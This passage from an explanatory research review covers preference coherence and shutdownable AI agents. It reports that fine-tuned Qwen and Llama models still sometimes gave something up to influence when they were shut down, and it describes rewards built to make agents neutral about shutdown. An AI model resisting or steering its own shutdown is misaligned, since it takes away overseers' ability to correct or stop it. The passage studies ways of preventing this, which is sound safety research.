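The program made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used. Repeating the correction helped further, and correcting for negation and then for paraphrase improved consistency on both. But the program didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. In the example above, it would return 0.45 for the event even if a well-informed forecaster would say 0.9. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass the negation and paraphrase checks, but it would fail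 the conditional probability check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Rewarding accuracy can reduce contradictions, as in the forecasting experiment that Andrews reviews, but removing contradictions gives the model no new information about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest, but didn't try, training a model on the program's corrected forecasts and repeating the process, roughly as AlphaZero learned from its own search.

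Irpan and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour without retraining it. Before they developed activation training, they ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt containing a user's wrong suggestion and replaced its internal activity with activity recorded from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. When they replaced the activity at only one layer, the rate was 65%. The same weights could therefore produce much more consistent behaviour, but this method needs a version of every prompt without the suggestion, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

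### Training a gap in preferences

If training can make preferences more coherent, it may also be able to leave some deliberately incomplete. Thornley's plan for agents that don't resist shutdown depends on this. He wants an agent to have preferences between two histories only if they have the same length. The agent would try to do well however long it ran, but would have no preference about the length of the run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that such an agent wouldn't spend resources to make a longer run more likely, and so wouldn't spend them resisting shutdown.

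Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to behave this way in gridworlds, which are small artificial worlds made of squares. Imagine an agent that collects coins on a grid and can press a button to delay its shutdown. Ordinary training would teach it to press the button whenever this led to more coins. The researchers instead used a reward that shrinks when the agent repeatedly chooses the same length of run. A simplified version for one run is

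reward = λⁿ × c/m

where c is the value of the coins collected, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, n is the number of times it has already chosen that length in the current series, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs that contain more coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent always collects as many coins as it can. Over ten runs, choosing the same length every time earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or about 6.5 in total. Choosing between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, earns about 8.0 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but an agent that can't remember its earlier runs can't alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible. If it collected only half the available coins, it would earn half as much.

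The researchers score the agents on two measures. Usefulness is how well an agent pursues its goal given the length of the run. Neutrality is how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0 for neutrality, one that splits its choices 90 to 10 scores about 0.47, and one that splits them evenly scores 1. Thornley and colleagues found that their agents learned to be useful and neutral.

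*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks and to situations the agents hadn't trained in. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the resulting scores in gridworlds as near-optimal on both measures. On new gridworlds, agents trained with the special reward were more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% under one standard training algorithm and 18% under another. At least in these small worlds, the gap in preferences didn't make the agents less competent.

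Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave them an unfamiliar choice in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

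The fine-tuned Qwen model would influence its shutdown on about 1% of prompts with greedy selection, but about 30% of the time with sampling. A truly neutral agent would never give anything up to do this. The training generalised, but the model still assigned some probability to the behaviour.

Random choice alone doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. As with the Fabergé egg, we can test for the difference by slightly improving one option. An indifferent agent would choose the longer run if someone added a coin to it. Under the simplified reward, the extra coin raises both c and m, so the agent has no reason to change how often it chooses that length. It should still take the extra coin whenever it makes a long run. This behavior is consistent with a preferential gap between lengths and ordinary preferences within each length.

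Whether these preferences count as incomplete depends on the outcome space. If the outcome is a single run, the agent's preferences have a gap between short and long runs. If it is the whole series of runs, the agent maximises total reward, and a single utility function describes its behaviour. So the experiment shows that a reward can remove a preference about length as readily as ordinary rewards create one, but it doesn't show that incompleteness survives every kind of pressure.

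This counts against the idea that training for competence must close every gap in an agent's preferences. It also counts against a strict design explanation, because the agents had the same design as those trained with an ordinary reward. But nobody tried to close the gap. Later training that rewarded longer runs would presumably close it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts applies to agents that can change how they make decisions, and these agents couldn't. The first paper claims only "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents.

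### Different designs under the same training

Few experiments have varied a system's design while keeping the training the same from the start. Hägele and colleagues varied the size of the networks in their imitation experiment, but all of them were transformers. MuZero and the model-free version it was compared with differed in both planning and training rule. Cullen and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama the same kind of fine-tuning, but the two models had already been trained differently.

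Pres and colleagues explain part of this shortage. Researchers used to build desired regularities into the network. For example, they designed image networks that respond the same way to an object wherever it appears. These designs often gained little over larger, more general networks, so developers now rely mostly on data to shape behaviour.

Nobody seems to have trained different designs on the same choices and compared the coherence of their preferences. A good experiment would include at least three designs. In the first, a network reads two options together and picks one. In the second, the same layers read one option at a time and give it a number, and the software picks the option with the higher number. The third is the first design with a record of earlier choices added. All three would train on the same examples for the same number of steps. Half of the networks of each design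 would be rewarded for each answer separately, and the other half would also lose reward when their answers conflicted.

The second design can't produce a cycle or favour the first option, so we would learn little about how training affects it by counting cycles. It could still value a worse kayak above a better one, or a coin toss between two prizes above both prizes. The test should measure mistakes like these, and the training penalty should not include them.

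If design matters most, the three groups should differ on these tests with or without the penalty. If pressure matters most, the penalty should make every group more consistent, including on kinds of inconsistency it didn't cover. To test the mixed view, the experimenter would also change features such as an object's colour and check whether the penalty altered which features affected the networks' choices or only how consistently they used them.

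The networks would need to reach similar accuracy, since a more capable network could score better for that reason alone. Each version would also need several training runs from different random starting weights. Small networks would make the repeated runs practical, but they would have to choose between simple things, such as coloured objects with prices, because a Moral Machine dilemma would be too complex for them.
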